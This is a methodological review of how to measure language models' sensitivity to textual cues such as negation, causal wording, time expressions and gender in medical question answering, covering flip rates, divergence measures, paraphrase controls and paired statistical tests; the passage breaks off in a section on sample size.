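In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to propose input changes that would alter their own predictions. They used three tasks, including predicting heart disease from a person's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers ran every combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would alter each prediction. OpenAI's o3 always proposed a change that worked, but for heart disease its changes exceeded the smallest one by an average of half the data's full range. When told to make the smallest change possible, it usually changed too little, so only about 40%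 of its proposals worked. It found the exact smallest change for heart disease in 17.5% of cases.

Models may do better with words than with numerical thresholds. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit texts so that their own judgments would reverse. The models had judged film reviews and whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling of model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, although the smallest edit that would reverse a judgment of a film review is unknown. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence. Asking a model to state its reasons first brought its edits closer to the words people had marked but made them less likely to change its answer,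 so an explanation can look more sensible while describing the model less accurately.

A proposed edit that changes the model's answer is a useful candidate for a cue test, but it may still be medically unsound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts an edit to a clinical case as valid only if it is realistic and makes the new answer more appropriate.

A model's own explanations carry some information about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that such explanations helped people predict a model's answers to altered questions, though how much they helped depended on the type of alteration.

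### Relevance according to trainees and models

A model's explanation can be faithful without agreeing with medical experts, since the model might accurately report that it relied on a bad clue. In MedPAIR, which compares physician trainees with models, GPT-4o labeled the relevance of each sentence, and its labels agreed with the trainees' only 47.7% of the time. Yet removing the sentences that the trainees considered unnecessary made only 2.1% to 6.5% of its correct answers wrong, depending on the source of the questions. GPT-4o rarely needed those sentences, even though its labels suggested a large disagreement with the trainees about what mattered.

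GPT-4o's relevance labels were still useful for filtering the text. When Hao and colleagues removed the sentences it had marked as less relevant, its accuracy rose by 1.8 to 10.4 percentage points across the four sources.

A physician who reviewed the trainees' labels noticed that the less relevant text contained more negative findings and patient history, while the highly relevant text contained more comparisons, such as "increased". Many negations in patient descriptions are routine, so a low total attribution score for negation may be appropriate there.

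### Choosing which cues to edit

Attribution scores are good enough for choosing which cues to test if they clearly beat random scores on the same model and the same kind of text. Words that rank high by both Shapley values and integrated gradients are the best ones to test first. The tester should also include a random sample of low-scoring cues, and mask cues together when they give the same information, because otherwise repeated cues may never be selected. A closed model's own explanations and proposed edits can supply more cues to test, but a cue they leave out may still matter.

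A leave-one-out score is enough to show how one deletion affects a model's output on one question, because it is measured by making that deletion. Shapley values and integrated gradients are enough to describe how a model's probability differs from a stated baseline. No attribution score is enough to show that a model has understood a cue, because there is no known correct score to compare it with.

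In the belquor abstract, "not" could get a high score because the model uses it to determine that bleeding was no more common with the drug, or because the model tends to answer "no" whenever "not" appears anywhere in the text. Moving "not" from the bleeding sentence to the one about hospital stays would distinguish these explanations. The correct answer about bleeding would become "yes", but a model that responds only to the word's presence would still answer "no".

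## Calculating sensitivity and coverage

After running the edited questions, the tester has to summarize hundreds of results in a few numbers for each cue category. Depending on the measure, the same results can make either negation or causal wording look more important.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of edited questions on which the model's answer changes:

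$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y'_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of edited questions, and $y_i$ and $y'_i$ are the model's answers to question $i$ before and after the edit. The term in the sum is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they don't.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what this measure misses. An edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so there is no flip, although the probability of "no" has tripled.

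The log-probability does reflect this shift, changing by ln 0.85 − ln 0.95 = −0.11. Many researchers prefer log-odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), which compare an answer with its alternatives. These fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21.

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares all the answer probabilities before the edit, $P$, with all those after it, $Q$:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

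$M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, which here is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no". JSD is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if it moves all the probability from one answer to another. For this edit it is 0.021. Matton and colleagues compared explanations with effects using Kullback-Leibler divergence, which leaves out the averaging. It gives 0.070 for a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 but 0.051 for the reverse, while JSD is the same in both directions.

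| Probability of "yes" | Flip? | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | −0.11 | −1.21 | 0.021 |
| 0.52 to 0.48 | Yes | −0.08 | −0.16 | 0.001 |
| 0.95 to 0.05 | Yes | −2.94 | −5.89 | 0.714 |

The edit in the middle row has the smallest effect by every measure except the flip rate, which is the same for that edit and the one in the last row. JSD doesn't show whether the model moved toward the correct answer or away from it, but log-odds do. In a general-domain test, Yang and colleagues changed the gender in short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds for "professor" by about 0.5. But the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, because most of the answers were far from the point where they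 would change.

Small shifts are harder to detect when the tester has to estimate probabilities from repeated runs. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) ran each general-domain question 100 times, and another 100 times for every token removed. A fall from 95 "yes" answers to 85 is close to the smallest change that 100 runs can detect.

Flip rates also depend on how many edits each question gets. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if any of several paraphrases changes the answer. If each paraphrase has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, the flip rate is 5% with one paraphrase and 23% with five. On 500 questions, this measure ranked the models in the same order as a comparison of all pairs of paraphrases, so it is adequate for comparing models. But it would distort a comparison of cue categories,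 because a patient description with seven negations and one causal verb would have seven chances to flip for negation and only one for causal verbs.

*PSF-Med* also excludes answers such as "cannot determine", but in a cue test such an answer can be correct after an edit that removes the result.

### Sensitivity, coverage and overall effect

Suppose that $n_c$ of $N$ questions contain a cue category and that editing it changes the answer to $f_c$ of them. Then:

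$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{f_c}{n_c} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{n_c}{N} \qquad \text{overall effect} = \frac{f_c}{n_c}\times\frac{n_c}{N} = \frac{f_c}{N}$$

The table applies these formulas to an invented test with 1,000 questions.

| Category | Questions with the cue | Flips | Sensitivity | Coverage | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 620 | 186 | 30% | 62% | 18.6% |
| Causal wording | 150 | 60 | 40% | 15% | 6.0% |
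| Time expressions | 480 | 48 | 10% | 48% | 4.8% |

Causal wording has the highest sensitivity and the lowest coverage. Negation has by far the largest overall effect, and causal wording ranks slightly above time expressions on this measure even though it appears in less than a third as many questions. A tester can use sensitivity to find out how strongly the model reacts to a causal verb, and overall effect to predict how many answers would change if a program removed every "not" from this dataset.

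Coverage and overall effect are specific to each dataset. If only 50 of 1,000 short recall questions contained a negation, the same sensitivity of 30% would give an overall effect of 1.5%. Sensitivity can also change, because the cues may be less relevant to the new questions. Estimates of sensitivity are also less certain for rare categories. With 150 questions, the true sensitivity to causal wording could plausibly be between 32% and 48%.

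A sensitivity of 30% to negation may look low, but many negations have nothing to do with the question. Suppose that the edit should change the answer to only 200 of the 620 questions. Two models with the same sensitivity could then read the text very differently:

| | Flips among 200 answers that should change | Flips among 420 answers that should stay the same | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 170 (85%) | 16 (4%) | 30% |
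| Model B | 60 (30%) | 126 (30%) | 30% |

Editing a relevant negation nearly always changes Model A's answer, while editing an irrelevant one does not. Model B's answer changes equally often in both cases. *CLIR-Bench* (2026), a test of question answering on patients' measurements over time, therefore reports separate rates of answer changes for relevant and irrelevant edits. When researchers edited the measurements that determined the answer, all four groups of models changed their answers less than 1.2% of the time.

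An average can also hide large differences between similar questions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but its accuracy fell to about 0% when the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". Nearly identical questions were sensitive to different words. A sensitivity of 30% for a category could mean that every question flips in about 30% of runs or that 30% of the questions flip every time, so the results for each question are worth checking.

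### Correcting for the number of words edited

Removing three negations from a text changes more of it than removing one causal verb, so part of the difference in effect may come from the amount of editing. One correction is to divide each sensitivity by the number of words changed. If the negation edits in the example changed three words on average and the causal edits changed one, the sensitivities would be 10% and 40% per word.

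The effect of an edit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of words changed. Yang and colleagues paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the tokens in patient descriptions and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The flip rate rose from 6% to 14%, so twelve times as much editing caused a little more than twice as many flips. Dividing the flip rate by the number of words changed would therefore make long edits look weaker than they are. Editing one cue per question, or comparing only edits of similar size, is better.

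A tester using attribution scores can compare a category's share of the total score with its share of the words. *TAME*, which is not a question-answering study, does this for the text used to train a Llama model. Medical words made up 2.9% of the tokens but received 0.44% of the attribution in the top percentile, while words that express certainty made up 5.3% and received 12.9%, or 2.4 times their share.

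Rare words also tended to get higher scores in that study. The researchers therefore sorted the tokens into five groups by how unexpected they were and repeated the comparison within each group. The words expressing certainty still received more than their share, although in one group the ratio was only 1.03. "Denies" is rarer than "no", so a comparison of negation cues needs a similar check.

### Words in two categories

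The three categories in the example appear 1,250 times in 1,000 questions, so some questions contain more than one category. Their overall effects can't be added to get a combined effect of 29.4%, because the answer to the same question may flip after a negation edit and also after a time edit.

A word that belongs to two categories causes a more serious problem. Suppose that in 40 of the questions, "never" is both the only negation and the only time expression, and that replacing it flips 24 answers. These flips count toward both categories. Without the 40 questions, sensitivity to negation falls from 30% to 28% (162 of 580), but sensitivity to time expressions falls from 10% to 5.5% (24 of 440). Half of the flips counted for time expressions came from this one word. Splitting each flip equally between the categories would hide this, which is another reason to keep the results for "never"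 separate.

Sometimes one edit changes two categories of cue at once. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of language models as peer reviewers, rewrote 504 research papers to sound more or less confident. The rewrites changed both hedges and boosters (words that express certainty, such as "clearly"). To separate their effects, the researchers removed the added boosters from the confident versions and, in another test, added boosters to the hedged versions. More hedging consistently lowered the review scores. Removing the boosters had a significant effect on only one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without these tests, the researchers could have attributed an effect that came mostly from hedges to boosters.

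### Cues that matter only together

In the doctor's note "Afebrile, no fever", masking "afebrile" and "no" together did more than their separate effects would suggest. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called the interaction:

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

Editing each cue alone has effects $E_A$ and $E_B$, and editing both has effect $E_{AB}$. In the note, the interaction is 0.8 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is positive because each cue can partly replace the other.

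Two cues can also cancel each other out. Given the sentence "Bleeding was not uncommon" and the question "Was bleeding common?", a good model might give "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the tester either deletes "not" or changes "uncommon" to "common", the probability might fall to 0.1. If the tester does both, the sentence becomes "Bleeding was common" and the probability returns to 0.9. The separate effects are 0.8 each and the joint effect is 0, so the interaction is −1.6.

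*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) shows the same problem in film reviews. The word "not" makes a review positive in "not bad" and negative in "not good", so its signed effects can cancel out when averaged.

Measuring the interaction between two edits requires four versions of each question: the original, one with each edit alone, and one with both. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri, 2026) used this kind of design, expanding 150 MedQA questions into 1,650 versions by adding words that identify a patient's cultural group, details that only suggest it, or both. With five cue categories, testing every combination takes 32 versions of each question, while testing only single categories and pairs takes 16.

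For *CLExEval* (2026), clinicians removed clues from 40 cases one after another, starting with the name of the diagnosis and then the strongest clue. This method needs only five versions of each case and shows how many clues can be removed before a model fails. But if accuracy drops when the second clue is removed, the tester can't tell whether that clue mattered on its own or only because the first was already missing.

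### Other measures called coverage

Some researchers use "coverage" for different quantities, one of which describes a dataset and can be calculated without a model. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a general-domain task in which a model receives a claim and a reason and chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

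Niven and Kao suspected that models could often choose correctly just by looking for "not". They defined three measures for a cue $k$ in a dataset of $n$ questions:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[k \text{ is in exactly one option of question } i]$$

$$\pi_k = \frac{r_k}{\alpha_k} \qquad\qquad \xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

Applicability, $\alpha_k$, is the number of questions in which the cue could help a model choose because it appears in only one option. For example, a question with "not" in both options doesn't count towards the applicability of "not". Productivity, $\pi_k = r_k/\alpha_k$, is how often a model would be right on the applicable questions if it always chose the option with the cue, where $r_k$ is the number of these questions in which that option is correct. Coverage, $\xi_k$, is the share of all questions in which the cue appears in only one option.

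Over the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. A program that chose the option with "not" and guessed when there was no such option would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 57%. On the test questions, where productivity was 0.52 and coverage was 0.77, it would score about 52%. "Not" alone therefore can't explain why BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on them. Niven and Kao note that the options contain many other cues, and BERT reached 71% when given only the two options. After they balanced the dataset so that each cue appeared equally often in correct and wrong options, BERT's best score was 53%.

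Sensitivity measures how a model responds to a cue, whereas productivity measures what a model could gain from using it. A cue can therefore have high productivity in a dataset even if a particular model does not use it.

In *Anchors*, coverage belongs to a rule about one prediction. The rule might be that a review containing "not" and "bad" is positive. A program keeps those words, randomly replaces others and runs the model again. The rule's precision is the share of these altered texts that get the same prediction, and it must be at least 95%. Its coverage is the probability that the rule applies to a randomly altered text:

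$$\text{cov}(A) = E_{z \sim D}[A(z)]$$

$A(z)$ is 1 if text $z$ contains the rule's words and 0 if it doesn't, and $D$ is the distribution of altered texts. If the program kept each word half the time, a one-word rule would have about 50% coverage and a two-word rule about 25%, however rare the words were in real reviews. This coverage can't be multiplied by sensitivity to get an overall effect.

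Rubric coverage is the share of an expected answer that a model's output contains. An example is the Consensus Match Score (CMS), the rubric score for cancer treatment that Turk compared with the Causal Sensitivity Score:

$$CMS = 0.6R_{\text{strong}} + 0.2R_{\text{tacit}} + 0.15(1 - V) + 0.05P$$

$R_{\text{strong}}$ and $R_{\text{tacit}}$ are the shares of strongly and tacitly agreed treatments that the model recommended. $V$ is how often it recommended treatments the oncologists had rejected, and $P$ is how plausible its other suggestions were. A model that recommended nothing would still get 0.15 for avoiding the rejected treatments. More importantly, a model that proposed the same drugs for every patient with pancreatic cancer could score well on many cases without using the rest of the record.

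### Gradient-based sensitivity in 2019

Sensitivity has also had another meaning. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, combined productivity with a measure based on gradients, the slopes that integrated gradients average. They used COPA, a general-domain test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The sensitivity of the score for question $i$ to token $t$ is:

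$$s_{i,t} = \frac{\lVert g_t \rVert}{\sum_{t'}\lVert g_{t'} \rVert}$$

$\lVert g_t \rVert$ is the size of the gradient for token $t$, and the denominator is the sum of the sizes for all tokens in the question, so the result is the token's share of the total. The researchers averaged these shares for each word and compared two versions of BERT, one trained on the original COPA questions and the other on a balanced set in which each pair of options appears twice, with a different option correct each time. The table shows the five words with the largest drops.

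| Word | Original training | Balanced training | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 7.98% | 4.84% | 0.25 |
| mother | 5.16% | 3.95% | 0.75 |
| went | 6.00% | 5.15% | 0.73 |
| down | 5.52% | 4.93% | 0.71 |
| into | 4.07% | 3.51% | 0.40 |

Kavumba and colleagues found that BERT became less sensitive to a few words with productivity between 0.7 and 0.9, but the largest drop was for "woman", which had a productivity of 0.25. A word with that productivity appears in the wrong option three times out of four, so it is as useful to a model as a word with a productivity of 0.75, because the model can learn to avoid options that contain it. Plotting sensitivity against the distance of productivity from 0.5 would probably have shown the link more clearly.

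Accuracy gives better evidence that BERT had used such cues. After the original training, it scored 83.9% on questions that a model could answer from the options alone and 71.9% on the others. After balanced training, it scored 74.7% and 74.4%. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, had a smaller gap (91.6% and 85.3%), which also disappeared after balanced training. The paper concludes that RoBERTa doesn't appear to rely on these cues, but its gap after the original training suggests that it relied on them to some extent.

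A gradient measures the response to a very small change in a word's numerical representation, while a cue edit removes or replaces the word, so the two measures of sensitivity are not interchangeable. Both models had also been trained on COPA questions, so they could have learned which words went with correct answers. A current model that answers from a prompt has less opportunity to learn one dataset's patterns, unless that dataset was in its training data.

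### Rankings on the same medical questions

No published study appears to rank negation, causal wording and time expressions by how much models rely on them, using the same biomedical questions. The closest studies remove types of clinical information, such as symptoms or laboratory results, and each type can contain many different cues.

Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, had GPT-4o remove one of six types of information at a time from questions in MedQA and Medbullets, a set of harder clinical questions. They excluded the 227 MedQA test questions on basic science, leaving 1,046, and tested eight models. *MedClarify* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on cases from three sources, including MedQA. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory findings, 16.6 without imaging,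 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. *Green Shielding* (2026) divides the clinical information into only two parts, symptoms and test results.

| Study | Questions | Order of effect, largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | MedQA | Physical examination and test results; current and past history; demographics and other details |
| Lim and colleagues | Medbullets | Current history; demographics; physical examination; test results; past history; other details |
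| *MedClarify* | Three sources combined | Laboratory findings; imaging; symptoms; physical examination |
| *Green Shielding* | MedQA | Symptoms; test results |
| *Green Shielding* | MedXpertQA (harder exam questions) | Symptoms and test results about equal |

The order changes between datasets and even between studies of MedQA. Lim and colleagues found that test results mattered more than the patient's history, which includes symptoms, while *Green Shielding* found that symptoms mattered more than test results. The studies used different models and divided the information differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Lim and colleagues write in their summary that examination findings and test results matter most, but this holds only for MedQA. They also write that removing demographic details made answers to complex cases more reliable, although on Medbullets removing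 them caused the second-largest loss.

These rankings are weak evidence about individual cues. Lim and colleagues include the onset and duration of symptoms in the current history, so removing the current history deletes time expressions along with the symptoms. A drop in accuracy averaged over all cases also reflects both sensitivity and coverage, so imaging could rank low simply because few cases include it.

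Another study, *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, compares changes to health-related terms with changes to other words. Its tasks include answering questions about medical notes, but it doesn't divide either group of words by function, such as marking negation or time. *ClinicalBench* reports results for negation and time, using different questions for each. When its system received labels showing which conditions were present or absent, accuracy rose from 66% to 89% on 110 negation questions but fell from 20% to 7% on 30 questions about changes over time, where the labels were a distraction. These results don't show which type of cue the model relies on more.

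Any ranking of word categories therefore has to come from separate tests. For negation, Yoon and colleagues used general-knowledge questions. They altered a model's internal state and measured how often it returned to its original answer and how far the gap in log-probability between the original and negated answers moved back. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) tests causal markers by asking models to find cause-effect pairs, and *CLIR-Bench* tests time with series of measurements. The results of these three studies can't go into one table like the 1,000-question example, because a larger effect in one study could come from its model, task or size of edits.

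## Comparing cue effects with ordinary wording changes

Language models sometimes change their answers after a rewording that keeps the meaning. If deleting "not" flips 30% of answers and swapping a synonym flips 10%, the 30% overstates how much the model relies on negation. A cue test therefore needs a control edit, such as a synonym swap, and the choice of control can change the conclusion.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases on MedQA

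Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on 919 MedQA questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped every gendered word, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". As a control, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the swap did. Two models based on DeepSeek-R1 answered all the versions.

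| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases. There is no clear sign that gender matters more than other wording changes, although the smaller model's 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias without the second column.

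The paper's abstract reports only the smaller model's result. The larger model responded slightly more to gender than to paraphrases, and Jensen-Shannon divergence shows the same pattern (p = 0.29 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger). The smaller model's result doesn't rule out a gender effect because, judging from its p-value, the test had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of two percentage points.

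### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the patient's gender, but it also introduces a word with a different frequency and different associations. A tester could instead change only the pronouns or add "Gender: female", and the model might respond differently to each version. In causal inference, such edits are called compound treatments because they combine the intended change with incidental ones. Cue edits have the same problem. For example, deleting "not" also shortens the sentence and moves the later tokens.

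One remedy is to try many wordings of the same change and check that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues chose to measure how much of the effect wording alone could produce. Since larger paraphrases flip more answers, they matched each paraphrase to the targeted edit by the share of tokens changed:

$$d = \frac{\text{tokens inserted, deleted or replaced}}{\text{tokens in the original text}}$$

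GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to come within 0.5 percentage points of the target. If it failed, the researchers kept the closest attempt that did not exceed the target. In a 58-token message about arm pain after sneezing, the gender swap changed one token, so the matched paraphrase changed only "somewhat" to "fairly".

### The MedPerturb reanalysis

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on triage, which is a clinical decision rather than a question about what a text reports. The group later used the same three decisions (managing at home, seeing a clinician, and getting a test or referral) in *Sense and Sensitivity*. A language model edited 100 of the cases in the same four ways, by swapping or removing the patient's gender and by adding hedges ("uncertain") or emotional language ("colorful"). The researchers measured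 stability with mutual information, which reflects how well the answer before an edit predicts the answer after it. The students' answers were more stable on nearly every comparison, and the researchers concluded that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style.

Mutual information also depends on how varied the answers are. A reader who says "yes" to half of the cases and never changes an answer scores 0.69, while an equally consistent model that says "yes" to 99% of them scores only 0.06. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a test or referral, so they would have scored low on those questions even if their answers had never changed.

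Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models, with matched paraphrases as the control. They ran 120 tests, covering four edits, three questions, five measures and two models, and five were significant. All five were for the colorful edit on the smaller model, and they reflect only two effects, one on advice about managing at home and one on advice about seeing a clinician. The edit flipped answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did. For advice about seeing a clinician, only the probability-based measures were significant.

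The main reason for the low count is that paraphrases often changed the answers about as much as the edits did. The test was also quite strict, requiring a p-value below 0.004, which excluded the effect of hedges on the larger model's advice about managing at home (p = 0.016). The sample was small, and on the question about tests and referrals, the smaller model answered "yes" in 99 of the 100 original cases, which left little room for a difference in flips. The lack of evidence for an effect in the other 115 tests therefore doesn't show that there was none.

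The uncertain and colorful edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. Many of the paraphrases used as controls fell short of that target, which makes the edits look stronger by comparison. But half of the colorful paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target, so the shortfall probably doesn't explain the whole effect of the colorful edits.

The reanalysis can't show whether models are more sensitive than clinicians, because no clinician read the paraphrases. Models could be more sensitive to rewording of every kind, including changes of gender and tone. *The Medium is the Message*, an earlier study by the same group (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues), supports this possibility. It found that swapping gender raised the rate of changed advice about managing at home by 7.8 percentage points, while typos raised it by 7.0 and extra spaces by 6.4, even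 though these two edits give no information about the patient's gender. The study itself raises the question of whether any change to the text could have produced such shifts.

### A gender effect in occupational biographies

Yang and colleagues checked that their paraphrase control could still reveal an obvious effect. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the two Llama models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, compared with 3% and 0% after paraphrases. To check that an irrelevant change would not register as an effect, they made each patient a year older and asked the same question. This had no more effect than a paraphrase on nine of the ten measures across the two models, and the tenth was borderline (p = 0.046).

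The method also detected a much smaller effect in the general-domain biographies of professors and nurses. Across 4,472 biographies, changing the subject's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both Qwen3 models. This drop was highly significant compared with the effect of either paraphrasing the biography or adding a sentence.

The researchers then repeated the test on 1,724 other biographies. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the difference in flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the difference in JSD still was (p < 0.001). JSD uses the shift in every biography, not only in the few that were close to flipping, so it can detect the same effect with fewer biographies.

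JSD ignores direction, so it can miss a consistent bias. In another general-domain test about decisions on people, describing a person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet by JSD, none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrases. If paraphrases shifted answers by similar amounts, but half toward "yes" and half toward "no", JSD would be the same for both edits, although only the demographic edit favors a group. Yang and colleagues did not run a directional test here because each change was compared with one reference person. A cue test can usually include direction because the tester knows which answer the edit should make more likely.

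### Repeated runs, added sentences and random deletions

The simplest control is to run the unchanged prompt again. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, 2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each and compared the actions it chose. The action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. This rate was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled drugs (17.9%), so a single noise figure for all questions would be too high for some and too low for others.

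Bellibatlu also shows why a flip rate close to the noise level can hide a real effect. Suppose that a model says "yes" with probability $p$ before an edit and $q$ after it. The chance that one run of each version gives different answers is:

$$F = p(1-q) + q(1-p) = \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] + (p-q)^2$$

The part in square brackets is the average noise, meaning how often two runs of the same version disagree. The edit adds only the square of the change it causes in the probability of "yes". If that probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the noise is 49% and the flip rate is 50%. Comparing the rate of "yes" answers between versions would show the full drop of ten percentage points.

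Running a model repeatedly on the same text doesn't control for the effect of rewording it. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers for each version of the MedPerturb cases and compared the effects of the edits with this sampling noise. The effect exceeded the noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in results.

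As another control, Yang and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, "A family member came with me to the appointment." The colorful edit flipped 26 percentage points more of the smaller model's answers about managing at home than this sentence did, and 10 points more of the larger model's. Compared with matched paraphrases, the differences were 17 and 2 points. The irrelevant sentence adds only a few tokens, while the colorful edit rewrites much of the message, so most of the edit's apparent effect on the larger model could be due to the amount of text changed.

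When a test deletes a cue, the closest control is to delete random words. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) did this on mathematics problems, removing 20% of the tokens from a model's written reasoning. Deleting the tokens thought to be most important did only 1.5% more damage than deleting the same number at random on one dataset, and 1.1% more on another.

In a cue test, the randomly deleted words should also be about as common as the cue. A random word from an abstract may be a drug name or a disease, and deleting it removes far more information than deleting a function word like "not". A fairer comparison for "not" would be a word like "the" or "with". Each question needs more than one random deletion, because a single incidental word can matter a great deal, as "hard" in "hard-working" did for GPT-5.2 in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. Matching words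 by frequency still doesn't fully control for grammar, since deleting "with" is more likely to make a sentence ungrammatical than deleting "not".

### Reordered answer options

The order of the options is another source of noise in multiple-choice questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options in 4,183 MedMCQA questions and reported that MedGemma-4B changed its answer 59.1% of the time on average. The rate was 72.9% when every option moved down one place and 36.1% when only the wrong options changed places. If these figures are right, a 30% flip rate after a cue edit would be little evidence of a cue effect in a test that also reordered the options.

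The figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to between 20.2% and 27.3% when the correct option moved, which is about what guessing would give. But when the researchers later tested four orderings of 1,000 questions and traced each letter back to its option, accuracy averaged 45.1% and varied little. The difference may have arisen because the first program compared letters without tracking which option each letter now stood for, and so counted a model that kept choosing the same drug as changing its answer. The 59.1% figure may therefore be too high, although answers across the four orderings still matched only 70.0% of the time on average.

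Testers should count flips by the content of the chosen option, regardless of its letter. In a general-domain example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a small model was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four orderings of the options and was correct only when "heat" came first, but a count based on letters would have recorded no flips.

Other models are less affected. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), shuffling the options changed the average accuracy of two models on six medical datasets by less than one percentage point. However, accuracy can stay stable even when many individual answers change between right and wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which uses law school admission questions, shuffling changed the results of small models on 25% to 30%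 of questions, with about as many becoming right as wrong. For the strongest models, the figure was 0.5% to 6.2%.

A cue test should keep the answer options in the same order before and after the edit. Repeating the whole test with a few other orders shows whether the result depends on the order.

### A paired test on the 1,000 questions

In the invented test with 1,000 questions, editing negations flipped 186 of 620 answers and editing time expressions flipped 48 of 480. Suppose that the tester also runs a matched paraphrase of each question:

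| | Time expressions | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Flips under both edits | 18 | 40 |
| Flips only under the cue edit | 30 | 146 |
| Flips only under the paraphrase | 25 | 22 |
| Flips under neither | 407 | 412 |
| Total | 480 | 620 |

Questions that flip under both edits, or under neither, don't show which edit has the larger effect. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other two counts. With $b$ flips only under the cue edit and $c$ only under the paraphrase, it calculates:

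$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the two edits had equal effects, $z$ would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For time expressions, $z$ is 5 / √55 = 0.67 (p is about 0.5), so there is no clear effect beyond that of rewording. For negation, $z$ is 124 / √168 = 9.6, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The negation edit's flip rate is 20 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's (95% confidence interval 16 to 24), and the time edit's is 1 point higher (−2 to 4). The original sensitivities of 30% for negation and 10% for time expressions made negation look three times as influential. Subtracting the paraphrase's flip rate leaves most of the negation effect but almost none of the time effect.

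### Sample size and multiple comparisons

"No clear effect" can mean that the test was too small. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report the smallest difference that each of their tests would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = 2.8 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

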